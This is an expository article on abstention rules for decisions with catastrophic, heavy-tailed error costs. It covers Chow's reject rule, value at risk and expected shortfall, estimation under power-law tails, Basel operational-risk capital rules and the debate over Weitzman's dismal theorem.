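# Abstention rules for catastrophic and heavy-tailed error costs

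## Abstaining by expected cost, and ways to measure the worst outcomes

In statistics and machine learning, a system abstains when it declines to decide on an input and hands it to a fallback, which may be a person, a further test, or no action. This is also called the reject option, or selective classification. Engineers build it into systems for medical diagnosis, product inspection and driving, where a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. Abstaining also has a cost, so the standard rule is to abstain when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of abstaining.

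Comparing the expected costs of answering and abstaining becomes awkward when a single error can have an almost unlimited cost, because a few extreme outcomes then dominate the average. Statisticians, economists and ethicists have proposed other criteria, including averaging only the worst outcomes, giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe, and abstaining on anything unfamiliar. Each might justify abstaining more often on high-stakes inputs, where an error would cost far more than on most others. Whether it does, and by how much, depends first on how the expected-cost rule already treats those inputs.

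### Chow's rule

A pharmacist reads a handwritten prescription and is fairly sure of the drug's name. She can fill it, or she can telephone the doctor, which takes a few minutes. Let p be the probability that her reading is wrong, C the cost if it is, and c the cost of the call. C may be random, since the same mix-up can hurt one patient and not the next. If she fills the prescription, her expected cost is p × E[C], where E[C] is the mean cost of an error on this prescription. If she calls, she pays c. So calling is the cheaper choice when

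p × E[C] > c, or equivalently p > c / E[C].

The ratio c / E[C] is the abstention threshold, the error probability above which she should pick up the phone. At that threshold, both choices are equally good.

C. K. Chow worked out the rule for character-recognition machines, first in 1957 and then in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The 1970 paper also showed how to calculate the error rate from the way the rejection rate changes with the threshold. Most later versions set the cost of every error to 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which abstaining costs c = 0.2, so the classifier should commit to a label only if the label's probability exceeds 0.8.

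The rule can be derived for each input separately, because the expected cost of a whole policy is a weighted sum over inputs, and minimizing each term minimizes the sum. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) derives the rule this way for any loss function. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, apply the same logic to predicting a number under squared error. The expected loss of the best prediction is then the variance of the outcome, so the system should abstain when the variance exceeds the cost of abstaining.

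The derivation also assumes that a correct answer costs nothing. If it does cost something, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) subtracts that cost from both c and C before taking the ratio.

### What the rule already does for high-stakes inputs

Suppose a pharmacist's call to check a prescription costs 1. Misreading the name of a skin cream costs 10 on average, and misreading the name of a heart drug costs 1,000. She should call if the chance of a misreading is above 10% for the cream or 0.1% for the heart drug. If she is 98% sure of each name, the chance of error is 2%, so she should fill the first prescription and call about the second. She needs no special aversion to disaster, because an error that costs 100 times as much already lowers the threshold for calling by a factor of 100.

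The rule loses this property if it uses a single average cost for all inputs. Suppose one prescription in a hundred is for the heart drug and the rest are for the cream, with errors equally likely on both. The average error then costs 19.9, so the threshold for every prescription is about 5%, which is half what it should be for the cream and fifty times too high for the heart drug. At an error probability of 2%, the pharmacist would fill the heart prescription, at an expected cost of 20, to save a call that costs 1. A more cautious criterion would look much better than this version of the rule, but most of the improvement would come from accounting for the heart drug's danger. A fair test of any other criterion is how much it improves on an expected-cost rule that uses the right cost for each input.

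Cheng and colleagues let the cost of abstaining vary by input while fixing the cost of a classification error at 1. This is equivalent to varying the error cost, since only the ratio of the two matters. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) scored classifiers on five datasets with a separate error cost for each example. The measured cost generally fell as the classifiers abstained on more of their least confident predictions. Weighting the training examples by cost did not always help. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, it led to a higher measured cost than ordinary training at every level of abstention. The classifiers abstained based on confidence alone, not confidence multiplied by cost, so the results apply to a weaker policy than Chow's rule with input-specific costs.

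The rule needs p, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* calls exact knowledge of the underlying probabilities impossible in practice. This is a problem for ordinary errors too, but catastrophic ones make it worse. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the system only has to know which side of the threshold it is on. With c = 0.2, for example, it doesn't matter whether a label has probability 0.88 or 0.96. That helps when the threshold is 10%, but much less when it is 0.1%. It would take about 3,000 similar prescriptions read without a mistake to establish, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below one in a thousand, and rare inputs seldom provide that many examples.

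The rule also needs c and C in the same unit, and people may reasonably object to measuring a death in minutes of telephone time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare Chow's set-up with two that avoid this conversion. In one, the designer sets a ceiling on the average error cost among the inputs that the system decides, and the system decides as many as it can. In the other, the designer sets the share of inputs to decide, and the system minimises the average error cost among them. They prove that the best policy in all three cases is to abstain when the input's expected error cost exceeds some level, and that only the level differs. So reluctance to assign a cost to abstaining is not by itself a reason to abandon expected cost.

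### Heavy tails, value at risk and expected shortfall

Rockafellar (2007) gives a better reason in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*. He argues that expectations mainly suit long-run operation, where ups and downs can safely average out, and that many decisions focus on the short run, with serious risks in the foreground. Nobody would accept a building that met its safety requirement only on average. The pharmacist's skin-cream errors will average out over a year, but a fatal error may happen only once in decades.

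The problem is sharpest when the cost is heavy-tailed, which means that its extreme values are likely enough to dominate its average. The standard model is the power law, or Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a cost above x falls in proportion to x to the power −a. The number a is the tail exponent, and the smaller it is, the heavier the tail. Take a = 2 and suppose that one error in 100 costs more than 1,000. Then one in 400 costs more than 2,000, and one in 1,600 more than 4,000. Under an exponential distribution, a common model without a heavy tail, the same starting point gives one in 10,000 above 2,000 and one in 100 million above 4,000. (When a is 1 or less, the power law's mean is infinite and Chow's threshold falls to zero.)

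The table shows how a heavy tail affects the average loss and the usual measures of the worst outcomes. It lists the losses on 100 filled prescriptions at each of two pharmacies. The losses differ only on the last prescription.

| Number of prescriptions | Loss on each, pharmacy A | Loss on each, pharmacy B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 70 | 1,000 |
| **Mean loss** | **2** | **11.3** |
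| **95% value at risk** | **10** | **10** |
| **95% expected shortfall** | **30** | **216** |

One prescription accounts for 35% of the total loss at pharmacy A and for 88% at pharmacy B.

*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines value at risk as the lowest amount such that, with probability β, the loss does not exceed it. Here β, the confidence level, is 95%. At both pharmacies, 90 losses in 100 are zero and 98 are no more than 10, so the value at risk is 10. It would still be 10 if the largest loss at pharmacy B were a million.

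Expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 1 − β share of outcomes. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, compute it from a sample by sorting the losses and averaging the worst ones, in this case the worst five. At pharmacy B those are 1,000, 50 and three of the eight losses tied at 10, which average 216. Averaging every loss of at least 10 would include all eight tied losses and give 113, which is a different quantity. Many papers call expected shortfall conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that the two are the same, and their definition requires the mean loss to be finite.

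Value at risk ignores the size of the worst losses, and its figure for two decisions together can also exceed the sum of their separate figures. For example, two independent decisions might each have a 4% chance of losing 100. The 95% value at risk of each is zero, because 4% is less than 5%. The chance that at least one goes wrong is 7.8%, so the value at risk of the pair is 100. By contrast, the expected shortfall of a pair never exceeds the sum of the separate figures. Acerbi and Tasche consider this property, called sub-additivity, so basic that they refuse to call value at risk a measure of risk.

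### Two other ways to write expected shortfall

Sorting losses is fine for a table and clumsy for choosing a policy, because every change of policy reshuffles the order. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that avoids the sorting. For a loss L,

expected shortfall = the minimum over ν of { ν + E[max(L − ν, 0)] / (1 − β) }.

Here ν is a trial cut-off, and the expectation is the mean excess over it, with losses below ν counted as zero excess. For pharmacy B at ν = 0, the mean excess is the mean loss, 11.3, and dividing by 0.05 gives 226. At ν = 10, only two losses exceed the cut-off, by 40 and by 990, so the mean excess is 10.3 and the expression equals 10 + 206 = 216. At ν = 50, it rises to 240. The minimum is the expected shortfall, and the ν that achieves it is the value at risk.

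Raising ν slightly increases the first term at a rate of 1 and decreases the second at a rate of P(L > ν) / (1 − β). The sum therefore falls as long as the probability of exceeding ν is greater than 1 − β. It stops falling at the value at risk, which is why the minimum is there.

For any fixed ν the expression is an ordinary expected cost, so one can use existing tools for minimising expectations to search over policies and cut-offs together, without first computing the value at risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed for simplicity that losses vary continuously, and Acerbi and Tasche later extended the result to losses that jump, as they do in the table. Researchers still use the formula. For example, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) use it in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* to limit the tail losses of investment portfolios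 and the toxicity of a language model's worst outputs.

Expected shortfall is also the largest mean loss that can be reached by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, provided that the new probabilities add up to one and none is more than 1/(1 − β) times the original. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) writes expected shortfall as this maximum. With β = 95%, the limit is 20 times the original, so the probability of each prescription in the table can rise from 1% to at most 20%. The mean loss is largest when each of the five largest losses has a probability of 20% and the others have zero, and it is again 216.

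Expected shortfall can be read as a way of distrusting one's own probabilities. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes it as the expected value under a worst-case perturbed distribution. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) proves a version for sequences of decisions, in which an opponent may distort the probabilities at every step as long as the distortions along any one path multiply to no more than a fixed factor k. The highest expected cost the opponent can cause equals the expected shortfall of the total cost over the worst 1/k of outcomes.

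The cap also limits how cautious the measure can be. When losses are never negative, expected shortfall is at most 1/(1 − β) times the mean. At the 95% level, it therefore gives a catastrophe at most 20 times the weight that the mean does, however large the loss. Pharmacy B's expected shortfall is 216, already close to its maximum of 226.

### Absolute priority, and what to ask of any criterion

A lexicographic rule has no such ceiling. It first minimises the chance of catastrophe and considers other costs only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when they share the first. Under this rule, the pharmacist would phone about every heart prescription for which a call reduced the chance of a fatal mix-up even slightly, however many calls that took.

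Chow could treat each input alone because expected costs add up across decisions, but tail measures do not. As Chen and colleagues note, changing one large loss can move both the cut-off and the set of losses that count as the tail. A pharmacist who minimised expected shortfall might therefore treat the same prescription differently depending on whether she was judging it alone or as part of a year's work. So one has to know what each criterion minimises, and whether it does so over a single decision or many together, before working out where the abstention threshold falls for a rare high-stakes input and how far that is from c / E[C] with the input's own costs.

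## Power-law error costs and the threshold they produce

Chow's rule uses only the mean cost of an error, so a heavy tail lowers the abstention threshold only to the extent that it raises that mean. A power-law tail can raise the mean, and so lower the threshold, by a large amount even when most errors cost about the same as they would without it.

Keep the cost of the pharmacist's call at c = 1. Suppose that every misread prescription costs at least 10, and that the probability of a cost above x is (10/x)^a, where a is the tail exponent. If a is greater than 1, the mean cost is 10a/(a − 1), so the threshold is

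c / E[C] = (a − 1) / (10a).

The last two columns of the table show the value at risk and expected shortfall of the cost of an error, given that an error has happened.

| Tail exponent a | Mean cost | Abstention threshold | 95% value at risk | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5% | 45 | 89 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 3.3% | 74 | 221 |
| 1.1 | 110 | 0.91% | 152 | 1,676 |
| 1.01 | 1,010 | 0.10% | 194 | 19,610 |
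| 1 | infinite | 0 | 200 | infinite |
| 0.7 | infinite | 0 | 722 | infinite |

When a falls from 2 to 1.1, the median cost rises only from 14 to 19, but the threshold falls from 5% to 0.91%. A pharmacist who is 98% sure of a name should fill the prescription if a is 2 and call if a is 1.1. When a falls further to 1.01, the median cost barely changes, but the threshold falls by a factor of nine.

At a = 1 or below, the threshold is zero, so she should call about every prescription she has any chance of misreading. The rule also no longer separates likely errors from unlikely ones, because a one-in-a-million chance of error and a one-in-two chance both have an infinite expected cost. If only heart-drug errors have such a tail, she should call about every heart prescription and keep judging skin creams by their own threshold. If skin-cream errors have one too, the heart drug's greater danger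 no longer affects the decision.

Infinite means occur in simple models, and some estimates for real losses imply them. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, point out that 1/U has an infinite mean when U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The a = 1 row of the table is the distribution of 10/U. They also collect published estimates of tail exponents for real losses, including 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes.

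### Estimating the threshold from past errors

The pharmacist does not know a. Suppose it is 1.1, and she estimates the mean from records of 1,000 past errors. On average, one error in 1,000 costs more than about 5,300. Such errors account for 53% of the true mean, but 37% of samples this size contain none of them. A sample without any averages about 51 instead of 110, which puts the threshold at about 2%, more than twice the correct 0.91%. Samples with one or two such errors come closer, but the median estimate of the threshold is still about 1.7%. With that estimate, she would fill a prescription that has a 1.5% error probability, at an expected cost of 1.65, to avoid a call that costs 1.

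The sample mean is unbiased, but in roughly ten samples out of eleven it is too low, which makes the threshold too lenient. The remaining sample contains a cost so large that the mean is too high and the threshold too strict.

Adding records improves the estimate very slowly. For a between 1 and 2, the typical error of the sample mean shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1 − 1/a)), where n is the number of records. Halving the error takes four times the data when the variance is finite, eight times at a = 1.5, and 2,048 times (2^11) at a = 1.1, where the exponent is −1/11. With two million records, the median estimate of the threshold would still be about 1.2%. The long run Rockafellar describes, in which ups and downs average out, would here take longer than any pharmacy will operate.

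If a is 1 or less, the true mean is infinite, so the sample mean never converges. At a = 0.8, for example, sixteen times the data typically doubles the average and halves the estimated threshold, and this continues for as long as she keeps records. Any one year's figure would look reasonable. Chen and Wang, following the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, stress that a sample mean is always finite, so a finite sample mean is not evidence that the true mean is finite.

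She could instead estimate a and calculate the mean from it. The usual method, the Hill estimator, takes the k largest costs, averages the logarithms of their ratios to the smallest of the k, and takes the reciprocal of the result. Because it uses logarithms, one enormous cost changes it much less than it changes the average. If all 1,000 costs followed the power law exactly, a 95% confidence interval for a would run from about 1.03 to 1.17, and the corresponding thresholds from 0.3% to 1.4%. Real costs usually follow a power law only in the tail, and Chen and Wang's rule of thumb is to use the largest 1% to 5%. With the largest 50 costs, the interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.4, which would be consistent both with calling about everything and with tolerating an error probability of nearly 3%.

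Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, show that these two methods can give very different results on the same data. They simulated 1,000 costs from a power law with a = 0.8 and an upper limit of 100 million, so the true mean was finite, at 5,940. The sample mean was 3,516, about 60% of that. The fitted exponent was 0.81, which implies an infinite mean. If abstaining cost 50, the correct threshold would be 0.84%, but using the sample mean would give 1.4%, and using the fitted power law would give zero.

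### Estimating expected shortfall

Expected shortfall concentrates on the worst outcomes, but for a power law it is infinite whenever the mean is. It equals the value at risk multiplied by a/(a − 1), the same factor that turns the minimum cost into the mean. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, note that expected shortfall is infinite whenever the mean is for heavy-tailed losses in general, and they assume a finite mean before they estimate anything. With a at 1 or below, a pharmacist who minimised expected shortfall would still call about every prescription she could misread.

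Value at risk does not depend on the size of the worst losses, so it stays finite at every a. As a falls from 1.01 to 0.99, the 95% value at risk in the example rises from 194 to 206, while the mean goes from 1,010 to infinity.

That leaves tails with a slightly above 1, where expected shortfall exists but has to be estimated from data. At high confidence levels, very few observations lie beyond the value at risk, so averaging them gives an unreliable estimate. Troop and colleagues use extreme-value theory instead. Above a high enough cut-off, the excesses of most common distributions approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which has a power-law tail when losses are heavy-tailed. This lets them fit that distribution above a cut-off lower than the value at risk, where there are more data, and extrapolate. Too low a cut-off biases the fit, and their contribution is a correction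 for that bias, together with a confidence interval.

The extrapolation is still sensitive to the estimate of a near a = 1, because the formula for the shortfall divides by 1 − 1/a. That is the same as multiplying by 11 if the estimate is 1.1, and by 21 if it is 1.05.

Another approach is to keep extreme observations from dominating the estimate. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, discard any observation above a ceiling that rises slowly as the sample grows. For their guarantee to hold, the loss raised to some power p above 1 must have a finite average, and the user must supply a bound on that average. When a is 1.1, p has to be below 1.1, and the guarantee again requires at least about 2,000 times as much data to halve the error. Holland and Haress (2020), in *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails*, offer a choice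 of robust averages and get a much faster rate, but they assume a finite variance, which excludes every row of the table above, including a = 2.

In *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) study a learner who picks the policy with the lowest expected shortfall in a sample. If the average of the loss to the power 1 + λ is bounded, for some λ between 0 and 1, the gap between that policy's true shortfall and the best available shrinks roughly as n to the power −λ/(1 + λ). They also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can achieve a faster rate without stronger assumptions. At a = 1.1, λ can be arbitrarily close to 0.1, and the exponent approaches −1/11, as it did for the sample mean, so expected shortfall is no easier to learn than the mean. The bound also carries a factor of 1/(1 − β), which is 20 at the 95% level.

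Mulumudi and colleagues also propose a truncated median-of-means estimator, which can tolerate some corrupted records. It splits the sample into blocks, limits the extreme values in each block, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. A few corrupted records can then distort only a few blocks, which have little effect on the median. They apply this estimator to the excess over a trial cut-off in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, and search over cut-offs and policies together.

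This protects against bad data better than against scarce data. The part of the error bound from corrupted records depends on their share of the sample, raised to the same small power. With λ near 0.1, cutting that share from 1% to 0.1% lowers this part of the bound by only 19%. The search is also practical only for problems with few parameters.

Their last result concerns the decision itself and is probably the most relevant to abstention. They construct a case with two policies, one of which has a strictly lower expected shortfall. Even so, adding or removing one of a learner's n observations may change which policy looks better. The probability of this is at least of order n to the power −(p − 1), apart from logarithmic factors, where p is the highest power of the loss with a finite average. With p = 1.1, halving that lower bound takes about 1,000 times as much data. This is an existence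 proof, with losses that change as n grows, so it does not show that any given abstaining system is this fragile. But answering and abstaining are also two policies, so if the tail is heavy enough, the choice between them for a whole class of inputs could depend on whether one disaster happened to be in the records.

The instability comes from the cut-off, which is an estimate. If few losses fall near the value at risk, a tiny change in the distribution can shift that value a lot, and the policy may change as a result.

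### Banks' losses from operational errors

Bank supervisors faced these problems when they began setting capital requirements for operational risk. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the international standards for bank capital, defines this as the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. Such losses range from mistyped payments to rogue trading. Cirillo and Taleb's examples include losses of $225 million at Bank of America from failures in systems integration and $6 billion at Société Générale from fraudulent trading.

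In 2002 the committee's risk management group collected more than 47,000 such losses from 89 banks. Moscadelli (2004), in *The modelling of operational risk*, pooled them into eight business lines and found that an extreme-value model described the tails well. According to Chen and Wang, his tail exponents ranged from 0.7 to 1.2, and six of the eight were below 1. They count two of the six as significantly below 1, while Cirillo and Taleb count three: corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement. A bank applying Chow's rule with these estimates would have reviewed every transaction that could go wrong in six of its eight business lines.

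The estimates started a debate about whether the usual methods of risk management made sense for such losses. In *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) raised the problem of diversification. Suppose two independent business lines have the same power-law loss distribution. A very large total almost always comes from one very large loss, so the total is about twice as likely as one line's loss to exceed a high level. The combined value at risk is then about 2 to the power 1/a times that of one line. This factor is 1.4 when a = 2, so pooling the lines helps, but it is 2.7 when a = 0.7, which makes the combined value at risk larger than the sum of the two separate ones. Cirillo and Taleb credit Neslehová and colleagues with naming the extreme case the "one loss causes ruin problem".

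Since expected shortfall was infinite for the worst lines, Moscadelli reported the median shortfall. This is the median of the losses beyond the value at risk, and it always exists. In the pharmacist's example with a = 1.1, the median shortfall is 286 and the expected shortfall is 1,676. Like value at risk, the median shortfall doesn't reflect how far losses exceed it, but it lies further out in the tail.

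#### Where the infinite-mean reading is disputed

The main challenge came from economists at the Federal Reserve. In *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan (2007) analysed six banks from the same collection separately. Simple fits again gave exponents of 1 or less for many kinds of loss. They called this implausible, because it implies an infinite expected loss and would require more capital for operational risk alone than large banks held against all their risks.

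They also had a statistical argument, which matters because an inconvenient conclusion is not evidence about a tail. The Hill estimator makes tails look too heavy in small samples, and the bias grows roughly in proportion to the number of losses included. So they calculated the estimate for many different numbers of losses, fitted a straight line, and extrapolated it to zero losses. The corrected exponents ranged from 1.16 to 2.00, which means a finite mean at all six banks. In the pharmacist's example, exponents in that range would give thresholds between 1.4% and 5%, instead of zero.

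De Fontnouvelle and colleagues could not rule out a thin tail at any of the six banks. The lognormal distribution, which they classed as thin-tailed because all its moments are finite, fitted about as many kinds of loss as several heavy-tailed distributions did. But its fit was also absurd in several categories, where it implied an average loss of less than a dollar even though banks were asked to report only losses above €10,000. The researchers called their results preliminary because they had only one year of data.

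Cirillo and Taleb object instead that a bank cannot lose more than it is worth, so the true mean must be finite however closely the data follow a power law. They fit the tail as if it had no limit, then convert the result to a distribution that ends at the bank's total value. Replies to Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem on climate catastrophe use a similar cap. With Moscadelli's estimates for corporate finance and a ceiling of 100 billion, the 99% expected shortfall is about 20 times the value at risk and 10 times the median shortfall. Halving the ceiling lowers the expected shortfall by 13% and leaves the value at risk almost unchanged.

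So the heavy tail still matters when the mean is finite, and the abstention threshold would still be very low. Chen and Wang agree that money is finite, but they defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better, and they warn that imposing a bound can give unstable or misleading results. They cite later studies that estimate the exponent at 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and 0.65 for detected frauds in firms. The bias correction is a good reason to doubt that all six of Moscadelli's lines had infinite means, but a weaker reason to assume that none did, because one bank records so few large losses in a year.

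#### How the Basel rules responded

The rules of the time let large banks use their own models, under what the committee called the Advanced Measurement Approaches. In the usual calculation, according to Federal Reserve guidance, a bank estimated the distribution of its total operational losses in a year and took the 99.9th percentile. This figure, a value at risk, was always finite but extremely sensitive to the exponent. In the pharmacist's example, the 99.9th percentile of a single cost is about 5,300 if a is 1.1 and about 193,000 if a is 0.7.

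The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed to abolish these models. The committee said that the modelling approach was too complex and that banks' practices differed too much for their results to be comparable. It did not mention infinite means, but it is hard to see how the results could have been comparable when two defensible exponents can give answers that differ by a factor of 36.

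The replacement took effect in January 2023 and does not require estimating a tail. The Basel Committee measures the size of a bank's business, based mostly on its income, and takes 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of the rest. It then scales the result by a multiplier, which is 1 when the result equals 15 times the bank's average yearly losses over the past ten years and rises with those losses.

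A bank with a business measure of €10 billion, for example, starts from €1.47 billion. Its multiplier is 1 if its operational losses average €98 million a year. A €1 billion fraud adds €100 million to the ten-year average and €1.5 billion to the figure in the comparison, more than doubling that figure. Ten years later the fraud drops out of the record, and the figure falls back.

That average has the same weakness as the pharmacist's 1,000 records. In most decades it will include none of the losses that matter most, and in the others it will give one of them too much weight. The standard reduces the effect of this by basing most of the requirement on the size of the business, and it lets national supervisors set the multiplier at 1 for every bank. The *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association of financial firms that pools data on operational losses, lists Australia among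 the countries that leave out loss history and Canada among those that include it.

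## Weitzman's dismal theorem and the replies to it

Moscadelli had tens of thousands of recorded losses, but there are no records of a catastrophe that has never happened. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this lack of experience can by itself make an expected loss infinite. His result, which he called the dismal theorem, is the best-known case of an expected-cost calculation that diverges. The economists who answered him proposed repairs that a designer of an abstaining system would probably also try, such as capping the cost of an error or ignoring outcomes that are unlikely enough.

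### How the expected value becomes infinite

Weitzman sets consumption per person today at 1 and treats consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage, as uncertain. The natural logarithm of future consumption is y, so y = 0 means no change from today and y = −4.6 means a fall to 1% of today's level. He measures the cost of the uncertainty by how much consumption people should give up now to secure one extra unit in the future.

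Weitzman assumes that the average of y is known but its scale s, which determines how widely outcomes spread, is not. In the climate example, s loosely represents how strongly temperatures respond to greenhouse gases. In the simplest version, y would be normally distributed if s were known.

People learn about s from n observations, which Weitzman compares to the findings of n scientific studies. Before seeing any, they give each value of s a weight proportional to s to the power −k, a form that does not depend on the unit of measurement. Any finite number of observations leaves some doubt about s, so they must average the normal distributions over all its possible values. The result is a Student-t distribution with a power-law tail, where the density falls roughly as |y| to the power −(n + k).

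With ten observations and k = 1, an outcome at least five sample standard deviations below the mean has a probability of about 1 in 3,700. A normal distribution with the same standard deviation would give 1 in 3.5 million. At ten standard deviations, the probability is 1 in 1.3 million, compared with 1 in 10^23 for the normal distribution.

The last part of Weitzman's model is the utility function, which converts consumption into welfare. He starts with power utility, a standard choice, in which an extra unit of consumption is worth consumption to the power −η. The number η is called relative risk aversion. He suggests a value of 2, so halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much, and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In terms of y, the logarithm of consumption, an extra unit is worth e^(−ηy), which grows exponentially as y falls.

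The expected value of that extra unit is the integral, over all y, of its value at y times the probability density there. Exponential growth in the value eventually outpaces any power-law decline in the density, so the integral is infinite. If s were known, the normal density would fall faster than the exponential grows, and the integral would be finite. More observations make the power law steeper, but no finite number of them removes it. Weitzman extends the result to almost any distribution in place of the normal, and to any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero.

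However, the infinity can come from consumption levels that have no physical meaning. With η = 2 and ten observations, value times density falls until consumption is about 0.4% of today's level, and then rises. With 1,000 observations, it keeps falling until consumption is about 10^−217 of today's level. The result therefore depends heavily on how low consumption can go.

### Weitzman's limit on the loss

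Weitzman sets a floor D on consumption, a starvation level below which people die and utility falls no further. He chooses it by analogy with the value of a statistical life, which is $10 million if people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying. He takes this value to be very roughly 100 times a person's annual consumption. His parameter λ is the same kind of exchange rate between consumption and risk, but for the end of civilisation or of life on Earth. With η = 2, D = 1/(1 + λ), so the floor is about 1% of today's consumption if λ = 100 and about 0.1% if λ = 1,000.

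Now suppose that a catastrophe that would end all life has probability q. Under this utility function, the share of consumption worth paying to remove the risk is

qλ / (1 + qλ).

For q = 0.5% and λ = 1,000, the payment is 83%, a figure Weitzman gives himself. It would be 33% with λ = 100 and 98% with λ = 10,000. The payment is finite in every case, but it depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows how to measure. Weitzman thinks λ could be estimated to within a factor of ten at best.

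The dismal theorem in its final form says that, for any given amount of data, the expected value of the extra future unit grows without limit as λ does. If λ is fixed, enough data would bring this expected value to its correct level, because people would learn that consumption is very unlikely to fall near D. Weitzman worries that for climate there is too little data and λ could be very large.

### Nordhaus's replies

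William Nordhaus argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) with the example of an asteroid that might hit the Earth and that $10 trillion could deflect. Power utility with η above 1 implies that society should pay even if the probability of a collision were as low as 10^−1,000,000, which Nordhaus calls unrealistic.

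He is right about power utility without a floor. Any chance of zero consumption, however small, then makes expected utility minus infinity, so any payment that leaves something to live on is worth making. But the example is a much weaker objection to the version with λ. At a probability of 10^−10 and λ = 1,000, the formula above gives a ten-millionth of consumption, which for the whole world is a few million dollars a year, far less than $10 trillion.

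Nordhaus also appeals to what societies do. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, a summary of his 2011 article, repeats two of his examples. Physicists run particle colliders despite reporting a tiny chance that an experiment destroys the Earth. An asteroid the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs has a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting the Earth each year, and the United States spent $4 million a year on tracking the threat. The asteroid figures are weaker evidence than they look. If such an impact killed all 7 billion people, the average toll would be 70 deaths a year, and governments often pay far more than $4 million a year to prevent 70 deaths. The low spending may reflect neglect, or doubt that tracking would help, more than a considered view about tiny probabilities.

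Nordhaus's main technical point is that a fat tail makes the expected value infinite only if the probability of very low consumption also declines slowly compared with the rise in the value of an extra unit of consumption. To test this condition, he collected falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The falls of more than about 15% followed a power law with an exponent of about 4.2. He calculates that with an exponent of 3, relative risk aversion would have to be at least 4 to make the expected value infinite, which is higher than economists normally observe.

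The margin is thinner for the worst cases. Among falls of more than 70%, the exponent was only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75 that Nordhaus says is too small. These were national disasters, mostly caused by wars and swings in commodity prices, and the affected countries still had others to trade with, so they provide little evidence about a simultaneous global collapse.

Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about the probability of extreme warming. Weitzman averaged the upper limits from 22 studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. After allowing for further feedbacks, such as methane escaping from thawing permafrost, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Nordhaus objected that averaging the upper limits of independent studies overstates the risk. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000,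 pooling them gives a much narrower range than averaging their limits. Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to estimate that a doubling would cause at most about 12°C of warming, which he thought ruled out an infinite expected loss.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman conceded that Nordhaus had a point in principle about combining studies, but he regarded most of the 22 studies as competing models, which cannot be pooled like repeated measurements. He wrote that he would still be worried if the 5% chance of warming above 10°C were really 2%. In *Understanding the Improbable* (2021), Conte and Kelly knew of no study that had tested whether the estimated distributions of warming decline exponentially or like a power law. Few or no data exist on how economies perform after warming of 7°C or more.

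Weitzman replied more broadly that his critics had taken the infinity too literally. One can remove it by bounding utility, cutting off the distribution or assuming a thinner tail, but the result then depends on the bound, cutoff or tail chosen. He added that Nordhaus used power utility in all his own models, so if that function gives absurd results for catastrophes, the modest policies those models recommend also depend on a questionable utility function.

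### Utility functions that have a limit

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, groups the criticisms of the theorem by whether they concern policy, fat tails or utility. He finds only those about utility convincing.

Policy critics, including Horowitz, Lange and Karp, pointed out that an infinite price for the first extra unit of consumption saved for the future only means that people should save more than a tiny amount. If people can transfer consumption to the future with certainty, they should still transfer less than everything they have. Millner accepts the proof but doubts that any climate policy offers such certainty. If the probability density of warming T falls as T⁻² and damage grows as T², expected utility is finite only when η is below 1.5. With a steeper damage function that Weitzman has proposed, the limit is about 1.15.

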